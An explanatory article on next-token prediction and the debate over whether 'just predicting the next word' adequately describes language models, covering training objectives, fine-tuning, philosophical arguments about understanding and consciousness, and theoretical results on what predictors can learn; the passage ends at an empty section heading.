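# Next-token prediction and "doing what it was trained to do": whether a simple training objective can describe complex, general behaviour

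## How language models are trained, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Large language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights, often many billions of them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Their developers first trained them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and the resulting systems can write programs, hold conversations and prove theorems. Some people conclude that whatever such a system does, it is "just doing what it was trained to do" or "just predicting the next word". Others think this description is false, or true but not very informative.

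### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A fixed procedure divides the text into tokens before it reaches the model, and may split words or numbers where a reader would not. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 took "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". They think this largely explains why these models struggle with sums on longer numbers.

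Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x_T is the last, and the bar means "given". This product rule holds for any sequence, so working one token at a time loses no information. A model with exactly the right next-token probabilities would also assign the right probability to every essay and proof.

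*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces next-token prediction to the mathematician Andrei Markov and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 proposed using real text to build a look-up table of how often each character follows a given short run of characters. Such a table has no entry for a passage that nobody has written before, but a neural network can still compute a prediction for one, and it can take thousands of preceding words into account.

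Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is cross-entropy loss. At each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take minus its logarithm, and average over the text:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

Suppose the training text contains "The capital of France is Paris", and that after the first five words the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8. The loss at that position is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the model had given "Paris" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6, because the loss is large when the correct word gets a low probability. An algorithm then calculates which direction to change each weight in the network to lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly. If the model now gives "Paris" 0.9, the loss is 0.11. These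 figures are invented, and a single real update usually changes a probability much less.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and then gives the full stop 0.5, the two tokens together have a probability of 0.4. Their losses, 0.223 and 0.693, add up to 0.916, which is −ln 0.4. Minimising the total loss over the tokens is therefore the same objective as making the training texts as probable as possible, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out. A critic who says the objective concerns only the next word and an admirer who says it concerns whole texts are describing the same quantity.

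Developers call this stage pretraining. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance, and training then makes billions of small adjustments to the weights. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at every position is the token that comes next. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the task has changed little across most major models, whatever their size or data.

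To write text, a program also needs a rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the opening "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. Always picking the most probable word gives generic and repetitive prose, so most systems sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature, then draw a word at random in proportion to them. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. When generating text, the model continues its own output, including any mistakes, rather than the real text it always continues during pretraining.

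### From a base model to a deployed system

Pretraining produces a base model. During pretraining, the model has to predict sentences like "The square root of 4 is 2", an example from Jurafsky and Martin. Web text also contains lists of questions with answers, translations, and documents with their summaries, so many tasks can be worded as next-token prediction. For example, if a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", "Charles" is a likely next token, followed by "Darwin".

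A less carefully worded request can produce a useless result. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the chapter on later training, reproduce two failures of an early GPT model. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When told to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of a document, but they aren't what the person wanted.

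Developers address this with fine-tuning, which is any later training that changes the weights. In instruction tuning, they continue training on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still next-token cross-entropy; only the text is different, and there is far less of it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the training objective. People rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training then pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the second model with an automatic check, such as whether a result is correct or a program passes its tests. In *Post-training*, a set of university lecture slides, Mueller and Gao (2026) describe reinforcement learning as learning through experience and the earlier stages as copying training data.

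Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the bulk of the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Lambert thinks modern practice now largely matches this description.

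The deployed system that people use combines the fine-tuned model with instructions, tools, memory and a method of choosing tokens. When someone types a question, the text that reaches the model begins with instructions from the developer that the user never sees. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, these are about 1,700 words long. Many products also treat certain outputs as commands to run a search or a program, then add the result to the text for the model to continue.

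In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin draws four distinctions that he thinks people should keep in mind, the first of which is between the pretraining objective and the deployed system. He gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects OpenAI's Codex model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Those lower scores come from several models, so the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the tools. Another comparison in the article does, because it tests the same model with and without retrieved documents. Access to these documents improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0% on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, without any retraining.

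### Four things the phrase can mean

"What it was trained to do" can mean at least four things. It can mean lowering the loss, performing the tasks that the training text contains (such as adding, translating and summarising), or doing what the developers wanted. It can also mean doing whatever training selected the model's internal parts to do, much as people say that hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts exist.

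The model with the lowest loss is not always the one most likely to give the correct answer. Suppose a base model receives a page from a seven-year-old's exercise book that ends in "17 + 25 =", and that on pages like it 70% of the children wrote 42, while 30% forgot to carry the ten and wrote 32. If each number is one token, a model that matches those proportions, with 0.7 on 42 and 0.3 on 32, has the lowest possible average loss, 0.61 nats. A model that puts 0.99 on 42 and 0.01 on 32 is better at arithmetic, but its average loss is 1.39 nats. If being trained to do something means lowering the loss, then the first model does what it was trained to do better than the second, even though it gives a wrong answer nearly a third of the probability.

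Addition is also among the tasks in the training text, and 32 is wrong as addition. One could answer that the page contains a different task, writing as a seven-year-old writes, and that 32 is a good attempt at it. The text doesn't determine which task it contains, so "the tasks in the training text" is an ambiguous standard.

The developers of a homework helper want the model to answer 42, or perhaps to give a hint about carrying. Jurafsky and Martin call the pretraining objective "misaligned" with what people need from these models, and developers use fine-tuning to try to correct this mismatch.

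Telling whether an internal part of the network has malfunctioned requires looking inside the network and having a theory of what gives a part its function. An answer of 32 may be a malfunction if training preserved the part because it carries tens correctly, but if training preserved it because it reproduces common mistakes, the part has worked as it should.

A system's behaviour also depends on the rule for choosing tokens from the model's predictions. When the model gives 42 a probability of 0.7, a system that always picks the most likely token prints 42 every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities prints 32 about three times in ten. A user would call the first system reliable and the second careless, even though both use the same model.

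### The dispute

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that language models understand nothing and write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper (2026) called this "highbrow misinformation" in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column in the magazine The Argument. That is Joseph Heath's term for claims phrased so that they are rarely literally false but still mislead.

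The exchange mixes three questions: whether the description is true, whether it is complete, and what it implies about whether the abilities are new, intelligent, or signs of a mind.

Piper argues that, because of the later stages of training, today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors. She installed the base version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, it treated the request as more text to continue. Today's assistants have been further trained to follow instructions. But GPT-2 is small and old, as she admits, so her comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effects of size and data. Instruction tuning, her main example of later training, also uses the same next-token loss as pretraining.

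A reader disagreed in a comment under the column, writing that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, that fine-tuning shifts the predictions, and that almost all the information is in the base model. Piper holds that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after the base model is trained. These last two claims conflict, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning can test them.

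They are partly talking past each other about whether the claim is true, because "prediction" has two meanings here. If it describes the network's output, the reader is right, since each run still ends in a probability for every possible next token. If it means estimating how some existing text would continue, it describes a base model well and an instruction-tuned model tolerably, since people or other models wrote the responses that the tuned model imitates. It describes a model poorly after reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of tokens that tend to earn reward, whether or not anyone would have written them.

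Piper has another argument, which doesn't depend on the training stages. A modern system can produce grammatical text that is as surprising as possible when asked, and she argues that it couldn't do this if it could only produce the likeliest token. She infers that prediction is a capacity the model has and can run backwards, not what the model is. This doesn't refute the description of the model as a predictor, because surprising words are the likely continuation once the request is part of the text. But that description explains very little, since the interesting question is how the network gets from the request to words that meet it.

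Lin lists "just next-token predictors" first among the six misconceptions he identifies, but he grants that the phrase accurately describes the mechanism. He thinks the mistake is to treat it as a full account of the system, or to use it to dismiss the system as cognitively trivial. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) similarly object to treating the learning objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

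None of this settles whether language models have minds. Piper had Claude find and fix a crash in a modified video game from a screenshot of the error message, and thinks it obtuse to deny that Claude is smart in any recognisably human sense. Lin allows that current models have substantial functional understanding (roughly, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks), but says they lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness. On these last points he is closer to Harper than to Piper, though he rejects Harper's argument from next-token prediction.

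## Whether being trained to predict text counts against understanding

Harper inferred from how language models write that they understand nothing. Linguists and philosophers have defended that inference more carefully than a magazine article allows, and the best-known defence is a thought experiment about an octopus.

### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. Meaning is then a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the intent behind it, and understanding e means recovering i. Training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system which learns only by predicting text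 can't learn the relation, however much text it gets.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thought of it, O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in response to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and O can't give a useful answer. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller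 gave it the bear question.

A second version uses the programming language Java instead of English. A model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but without any inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. They grant that this test is ridiculous and say that is their point, because the code alone doesn't contain the information about what happens when it runs. They also cite research finding that Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and that infants in English-speaking homes learn to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a visitor speaks to them but not when they watch a screen.

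The argument depends on what the training data leave out, not on the prediction objective. An octopus that watched the islands through a periscope while predicting B's replies would have the same objective, but the argument wouldn't apply to it. Bender and Koller accept this, and allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from datasets that label how one sentence relates to another. They also concede that GitHub contains unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, though they think developers would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary web pages contain a lot of similar material, such as error messages printed under the code that caused them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network can learn to use this material without being specially equipped to do so.

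The octopus story also combines a definition with a forecast. If meaning is a link between words and things outside language, then it is close to true by definition that text alone supplies only the words. The forecast is that O will fail when A needs something new, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. A look-up table would have to do that, but a system that had learned from millions of descriptions how ropes, sticks and bears behave might not, even if it couldn't pick a rope out of a pile of objects.

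GPT-2's useless answer is weak support for the forecast, since GPT-2 was a small, early model. Piper's example of Claude repairing a game from a screenshot is weak evidence against it, since a model that can use screenshots has learned from more than text. Bender and Koller themselves acknowledged a possible challenge from translation systems that researchers had begun to build from separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentence paired with its translation. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The second explanation would preserve their thesis, but if every success is explained this way, O's failure with the bear is no longer a test of understanding.

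The slogan for this idea comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describe a language model as a system that stitches together forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means random.) They argue that the apparent meaning comes from readers, who automatically form a picture of who wrote a text and what the writer wanted, even when nobody meant anything by it. They deny that the model's text is based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". To distinguish communicative intent from mere steering of the output, they suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it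 produces.

The point about readers shows that fluent text is weak evidence of a mind, which is a good reason to distrust a first impression. The claim that the network contains no model of the world is stronger, and researchers can test it by examining the network's internals.

### What a model "really" does

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into a language model is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, as "little star" is after "Twinkle twinkle" and "the Shire" is after a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went home to. A historical fact, a nursery rhyme and a fictional place are very different things to a reader, but that difference does not appear in the statistics of word sequences.

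Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, then imagines that Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda. A person, Bob, says Burundi, and so does BOT, a simple question-answering program. Bob can check a map, argue the point and change his mind, but the model inside BOT can't check its words against anything outside them. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares it to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", which can't be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because that isn't something anyone could know.

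Shanahan argues that solving problems that are not in their training text doesn't show that models do more than predict. He calls prediction "an engineering fact" about them. Prediction can involve more than copying text, because the distribution that a model captures is so complex that sampling from it can produce correct answers to new problems. For example, given "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", the likely continuation of "crick, crack ->" is "cruck".

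He finds it harder to settle whether a model reasons than whether it has beliefs. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and one can work this out without ever meeting a squirgle. A model's lack of contact with the world therefore doesn't count against the claim that it reasons. He worries instead about whether its reasoning can be trusted. A theorem prover's steps mirror the logic of the problem, but nothing guarantees that a network's do unless someone examines its internals and finds a mechanism that works this way.

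Some readers took Shanahan to mean that models are nothing more than next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He was asking when it is appropriate to use words like "belief", and he now wishes he had written that many intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that can find things out, for example by going to look when someone asks whether a pot is full. A bare model, which only turns text into probabilities, is far from being able to do this. A chatbot is slightly closer, and systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run programs or control a robot are closer still. Many of today's assistants are some way up this scale, so his argument supports Harper much less than its most quotable sentences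 suggest.

### Four kinds of debunking argument

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) look for what such arguments have in common. (Two of the four authors work at Google.) If a pen friend writes you sensible letters for years, they argue, you assume the writer has a mind, and you would need a reason to withdraw that judgement. They think the same default should hold for a chatbot. Someone making a debunking argument offers a reason to withdraw it, claiming that because of how the behaviour came about, it is no longer evidence of a mental capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues treat failures to generalise as a separate objection.

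Some debunkers argue that a mental explanation is superfluous, because something else already accounts for the behaviour. Others argue that it is impossible, because the system lacks something that the mental capacity requires. Either conclusion can rest on the model's training or on the way it works when it runs, which makes four kinds of argument. These examples follow theirs:

| | A mental explanation is superfluous | A mental explanation is impossible |
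|---|---|---|
| **Because of training** | A model reports conscious experiences. Its training text is full of people describing theirs, and that accounts for the words. | A model writes coherent text. Understanding comes only from a history of communicating with other speakers, and the model has no such history. |
| **Because of mechanism** | A model seems to assert things. Each assertion is a successful prediction of the next token, so there is no need to suppose that it has beliefs. | In a game, a model treats "pain" as a penalty. Its outputs come from multiplying matrices, which needs no body, and pain needs a body. |

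To show that a mental explanation is superfluous, a debunker must show that it competes with the debunking explanation, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the debunking explanation is better. The argument "it only predicts tokens, so it does not reason" must meet both conditions.

If "predicts tokens" describes a language model's mechanism, it is unclear why that description should compete with an explanation in terms of understanding. A woman reaches for a glass because she is thirsty, and also because certain neurons fired. Few people think the second explanation rules out the first. Some philosophers do argue that if the neurons are enough to move the arm, the desire plays no causal role. A sceptic about language models can make the same argument, but it applies to human minds as well. A sceptic who wants to exempt humans has to explain why two levels of explanation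 can coexist in a brain but not in a network.

If "predicts tokens" describes how a model was trained, it still doesn't clearly conflict with the claim that the model understands. The training text includes many tasks, and Grzankowski and colleagues count continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" as a logical reasoning task. This is a poor example because textbooks repeat the sentence so often that a model could complete it from memory. Shanahan's example about Gilfred, where the answer is "splonky", is better because it uses nonsense words. To complete such arguments reliably, whatever the nonsense words, a model needs some procedure that also works for words it has never seen. Training on prediction might or might not produce such a procedure, so the fact that a model was trained this way can't count against either possibility.

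If a model retrieved its answer whole, it didn't reason its way there. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by retrieving every reply from a gigantic store that people prepared in advance. Millière and Buckner say philosophers agree that this machine, called Blockhead, would not be intelligent. They add that neural networks can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no principle to learn, so the comparison isn't fanciful. But a sceptic who says a model retrieved its answer needs evidence of that. The fact that the model predicts the next token isn't evidence, because both Blockhead and a machine that reasons could do so.

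On the second test, the sceptic can argue that prediction already explains everything the model does, so adding reasoning makes the explanation needlessly complex. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity decides only between explanations that are otherwise equally good. Prediction explains everything the model does because it is compatible with any output. A model that continues "17 + 25 =" with 42 has predicted a token, and so has one that continues it with 32. Explaining all human behaviour as matter in motion is uninformative in the same way.

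They contrast this with the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Suppose a model correctly answers "in the basket". If it has a general ability to track what people believe, it should also answer correctly when the story changes. If it has matched the story to a familiar pattern, small changes should cause errors. Experiments can test both hypotheses, and prediction training is consistent with either. They argue that a sceptic who expects prediction training to produce fragile performance is relying on the pattern-matching hypothesis, which the sceptic has added. This overstates the case a little, because knowing the training objective helps predict which mistakes a model will make, though those predictions don't show that it never reasons.

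A sceptic who calls the mental explanation impossible must show that the model lacks some feature and that the mental capacity requires it, but doesn't need a rival explanation. Bender, Gebru and colleagues say that a language model's text can't be based on any model of the reader's state of mind. Grzankowski and colleagues find it plausible that models learn to represent people's intentions, either by predicting what people write or through RLHF, where the reward tracks what people prefer. That plausibility isn't evidence that models do so, but it means the sceptic can't assume they don't. In the argument about pain, the sceptic can safely assume that an ordinary language model has no body, but cognitive scientists still dispute whether experience requires one.

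Shanahan himself gives a reason not to put much weight on training history. He imagines a model that never learns to predict text. At first it produces random strings, and an astronomical number of human raters reward the few that contain something meaningful, such as "the cat". He thinks that after an enormous amount of time this model would have abilities comparable to those of an ordinary one. He concludes that the nature of the finished product matters more than the process that made it. If someone denies that an ordinary model understands only because it was trained to predict text, that reason does not apply to this model, even if the two behave alike.

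### "Just" a predictor

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks a capacity because its operations can be described in less abstract, more deflating terms. Describing a piano as hammers striking strings doesn't show that it can't produce harmony, and describing a brain as neurons firing doesn't show that it can't understand. The conclusion follows only if nothing that fits the description could have the capacity, and that claim needs evidence. General facts about a model, such as its objective, size and training data, are often not enough to establish it.

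A sceptic who prefers low-level descriptions also has no obvious reason to stop at prediction. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) ask why such a sceptic doesn't say that language models merely crunch numbers. A sceptic who singles out prediction is already taking a view about the model's function.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) object to the word "just" in the claim that language models just predict text. They quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a van Gogh painting consists of pigment in oil, but it is also a work of art.

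A more careful sceptic could add that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to show this for language models, or how to show the equivalent for brains. They also argue that if "everything the system does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has granted what was in dispute, and if it leaves understanding out, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. But the sceptic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing text that people accept as an answer, and then ask what best explains it. The first reply is stronger, because the sceptic's argument depends on a claim that nobody knows how to show.

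Identifying the two fallacies does not show that models understand. Everyone can see the painting's other qualities, but people dispute whether a language model has any, and Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that "just" has more force in such cases. Their view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent needs separate arguments.

### Levels of optimisation

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the commenters under Piper's column in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), where he argues that the slogan confuses levels of optimisation. Optimisation here means repeatedly adjusting something so that it scores better on some measure. Evolution optimised the human genome for survival and reproduction. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so it builds a brain that learns. On Alexander's account, the brain's most powerful way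 of learning is to predict what the senses will deliver next and adjust its connections to predict better. For AI, companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting the senses. People and models then solve problems using what this learning produced, such as knowledge about tigers or a method for adding numbers.

Alexander argues against inferring how a system works from what the process that produced it optimised for. Evolution optimised human brains for reproduction, yet a person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction, and a monk can swear celibacy. Alexander also discusses a task that is literally next-token prediction, deciding where a line of text should end. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude does this by encoding quantities, such as how far along the line it is, as positions on a spiral curve and comparing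 them by a kind of rotation. This method is very different from recalling how often a line break follows a particular word.

He admits that his comparisons are inexact. The comparison with evolution matches the outer process in humans to the inner process in AI, but he keeps it because it is useful for teaching. The comparison with the brain matches the levels correctly, but it depends on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain works this way. In the best-known model, which concerns vision, higher areas of the brain predict what lower areas are doing now, not what will come next. People also learn from reward and from handling things, and are born with a good deal of structure.

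Alexander's claim that his readers are also next-sense-datum predictors relies on one theory of the brain. If that theory is wrong, the comparison with evolution still shows that the target of an optimisation process need not appear in the thinking of whatever it produces. But the comparison can't show that what happens inside a language model resembles thinking. Alexander says the inside probably looks like a world model, and that claim needs evidence from studies of real networks.

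The comparison has another weakness. People judge whether a model understands by reading what it writes, and pretraining adjusted the model to write as people who understand do. Its writing is therefore weaker evidence of understanding, just as exam answers are weaker evidence when the candidate has practised on a million past papers. Evolution did not select people for how closely their words matched existing text. A child learns words for sadness from other people, but she cries before she can talk, so the evidence that she feels sad doesn't depend only on words she has learned.

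How much it matters that a model was trained to predict text depends on what we are asking about. If a model reliably gives correct answers to sums that nobody has written down before, it can do arithmetic, whatever its training rewarded, because answering new sums correctly is most of what we mean by doing arithmetic. The training matters more if we are asking whether a model has a toothache, because describing a toothache convincingly is not most of what we mean by having one.

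### Reports of experience

Grzankowski and colleagues single out reports of conscious experience as a case where the training explanation does compete with the explanation that the model has experiences. People often describe their pain, joy and boredom in writing. A model that learned to predict such text will produce similar descriptions, so its training plausibly explains its reports without assuming that it has experiences.

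Strictly speaking, both explanations could be true at once, since a model might have learned to write such reports and also have experiences. Probabilities make the point more exact. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some system has experiences, and it then says that it does. If systems with experiences say so half the time, and systems without them only 1% of the time, your estimate should rise to about 85%:

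(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

A model that has learned from human writing might say so 90% of the time in either case. Then your estimate should stay where it was:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1

With these invented figures, the training explanation removes the report's value as evidence but doesn't push the estimate below 10%, so it is no reason to conclude that the model has no experiences. Likewise, if developers fine-tune a model to say that it has no feelings, its denial isn't evidence either way.

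One can discount a model's claims of consciousness without accepting the rest of the parrot argument. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) finds little argument or evidence for taking such claims seriously, but holds that current models are surely more than stochastic parrots. Grzankowski and colleagues take a similar position. They would allow attributing beliefs and desires to models on undemanding accounts, such as one where a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They concede that such accounts may leave out much of what belief is in humans, and they urge far more caution about attributing consciousness.

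The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the wider difficulty the gaming problem. To judge whether an animal can feel pain, scientists look for behavioural markers, such as tending wounds, giving up food to avoid a shock, or returning to a place where it once received a painkiller. A crab doesn't learn these behaviours by reading about them, but a language model's training text contains many descriptions of how people in pain behave, and quite possibly the scientific papers that list the markers. The model can therefore meet the criteria whether or not it feels anything. Gaming in this sense requires no intention to deceive. RLHF could make the problem worse if people give higher ratings to a chatbot that seems to have feelings.

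The game in which a model treats "pain" as a penalty looks much like the experiment in which an animal gives up food to avoid a shock. But characters in stories usually avoid pain too, so a model that predicts text well would make the same choice.

This bears on moral status, the question of whether a being's interests matter for its own sake. Many people think that anything able to suffer has moral status. When testing an ability such as arithmetic, an experimenter can avoid memorised answers by asking new questions. But nobody knows of a question that only a system with feelings could answer correctly, so evidence of suffering has to come from something other than conversation. Andrews and Birch suggest looking at mechanisms. If research on animals showed which computations go with feeling, researchers could search for them inside a network. Another option is to train a model on text that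 never mentions experience and see whether it raises the subject by itself. Both are difficult, because scientists don't agree on which computations go with feeling, and so much human writing mentions feelings that the remaining text might be too little to train a capable model.

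## What predicting text well requires, in theory

Bender and Koller argued that there are limits to what a predictor can learn from text. A related question is how much a system must be able to do to predict text well. Part of the answer is mathematical and doesn't require examining any particular model.

### What a next-token predictor can compute

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so every way of producing text has a matching next-token predictor. For a chess champion who types out her moves, for example, some predictor would produce the same texts with the same probabilities, one token at a time, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. We therefore can't infer anything about the computation behind each token from the fact that a system writes one token at a time. But this only shows that the matching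 predictor exists. It might need more memory than any computer has, and training might never produce it.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable set of training texts for that function. The predictor is linear, meaning that it scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the tokens so far.

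A single weighted sum can't calculate the "exclusive or" of two bits a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A predictor can calculate it by first writing an intermediate token c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes the answer, which is 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. For the bits 1 and 1, c is 1 and a + b − 2c is 0, so the answer is 0. For 1 and 0, c is 0 and a + b − 2c is 1, so the answer is 1. One can break any efficient computation into small steps of this kind.

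The theorem holds only if the training texts contain the intermediate steps. Malach says that learning is still difficult, because someone has to supply texts that spell out the computation, and these may be very long or impossible to obtain. One of his examples is deciding whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones. The usual training methods need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ to learn this from inputs and answers alone. If the texts include roughly log n well-chosen intermediate tokens, a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently.

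He also trained a fairly simple network to multiply two four-digit numbers, using texts that wrote out every step of the school method. On 1,000 new problems it got 96.9% exactly right, while GPT-3.5 got 1.2%. GPT-4 had scored 5.3% in earlier research. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from this kind of training rather than from the design of the network. The comparison with the GPT models is lopsided, since his network had practised this one task on 100 million worked examples. He also reports that a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) got only 72% of individual digits right after training on the same kind of text, so the choice of network, or at least its size, mattered too.

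The theorem refutes the claim that next-token prediction cannot, even in principle, produce some computable ability, but it doesn't show that ordinary text will produce that ability. The training texts in Malach's proof include the intermediate steps of the calculation, so whoever writes them must already know how to calculate the function. Ordinary texts, such as published proofs and finished programs, often leave out the work that led to them.

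### When low loss requires skill

Ordinary text contains many tokens that only a skilled predictor can get right. Suppose a collection of text includes sums such as "4817 + 2956 = 7773", with each digit as one token and all ten digits equally common in the answers. A predictor that uses only the digit frequencies gives the correct digit a probability of 0.1, so its loss is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit. A predictor that can add has almost no loss on these digits. Memorising the sums is a poor substitute for adding, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

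A predictor that can add only the last column still gets the last digit right and saves 3.3 bits there, so training can improve the skill a piece at a time.

But the reward for learning to add depends on how often sums occur. If only one token in a million is such a digit, adding correctly lowers the average loss by about 0.0000033 bits per token. Improving the prediction of one token in a hundred by a tenth of a bit lowers it by 0.001 bits, about 300 times as much. A network with limited capacity and training time is therefore under little pressure to learn rare skills, and real models tend to make more mistakes on rarer tasks.

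No predictor can bring the loss down to zero, because text isn't fully predictable. The lowest achievable average loss is the entropy of the text. For the child's exercise book, it was 0.61 nats. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives the usual formula for how the loss approaches this floor:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, L∞ is the entropy, and researchers fit the other constants to measurements. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink. The formula predicts the total loss, but it doesn't identify which missing skills account for the remaining gap above the entropy. In the example above, a model with a gap of only 0.0000033 bits could still be unable to add.

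Williamson uses a harder example to challenge the "stochastic parrot" view. He hides one symbol in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. A reader used to mathematical prose can tell that the symbol names a point, but only someone who has read the previous page and can follow the geometry will be nearly certain which point. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding. This is persuasive for a proof the system has never seen, but Hartshorne's book is so well known that a model might have memorized the page. A model can also have a very low average loss while still getting tokens like this one wrong.

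### Predicting people and being one

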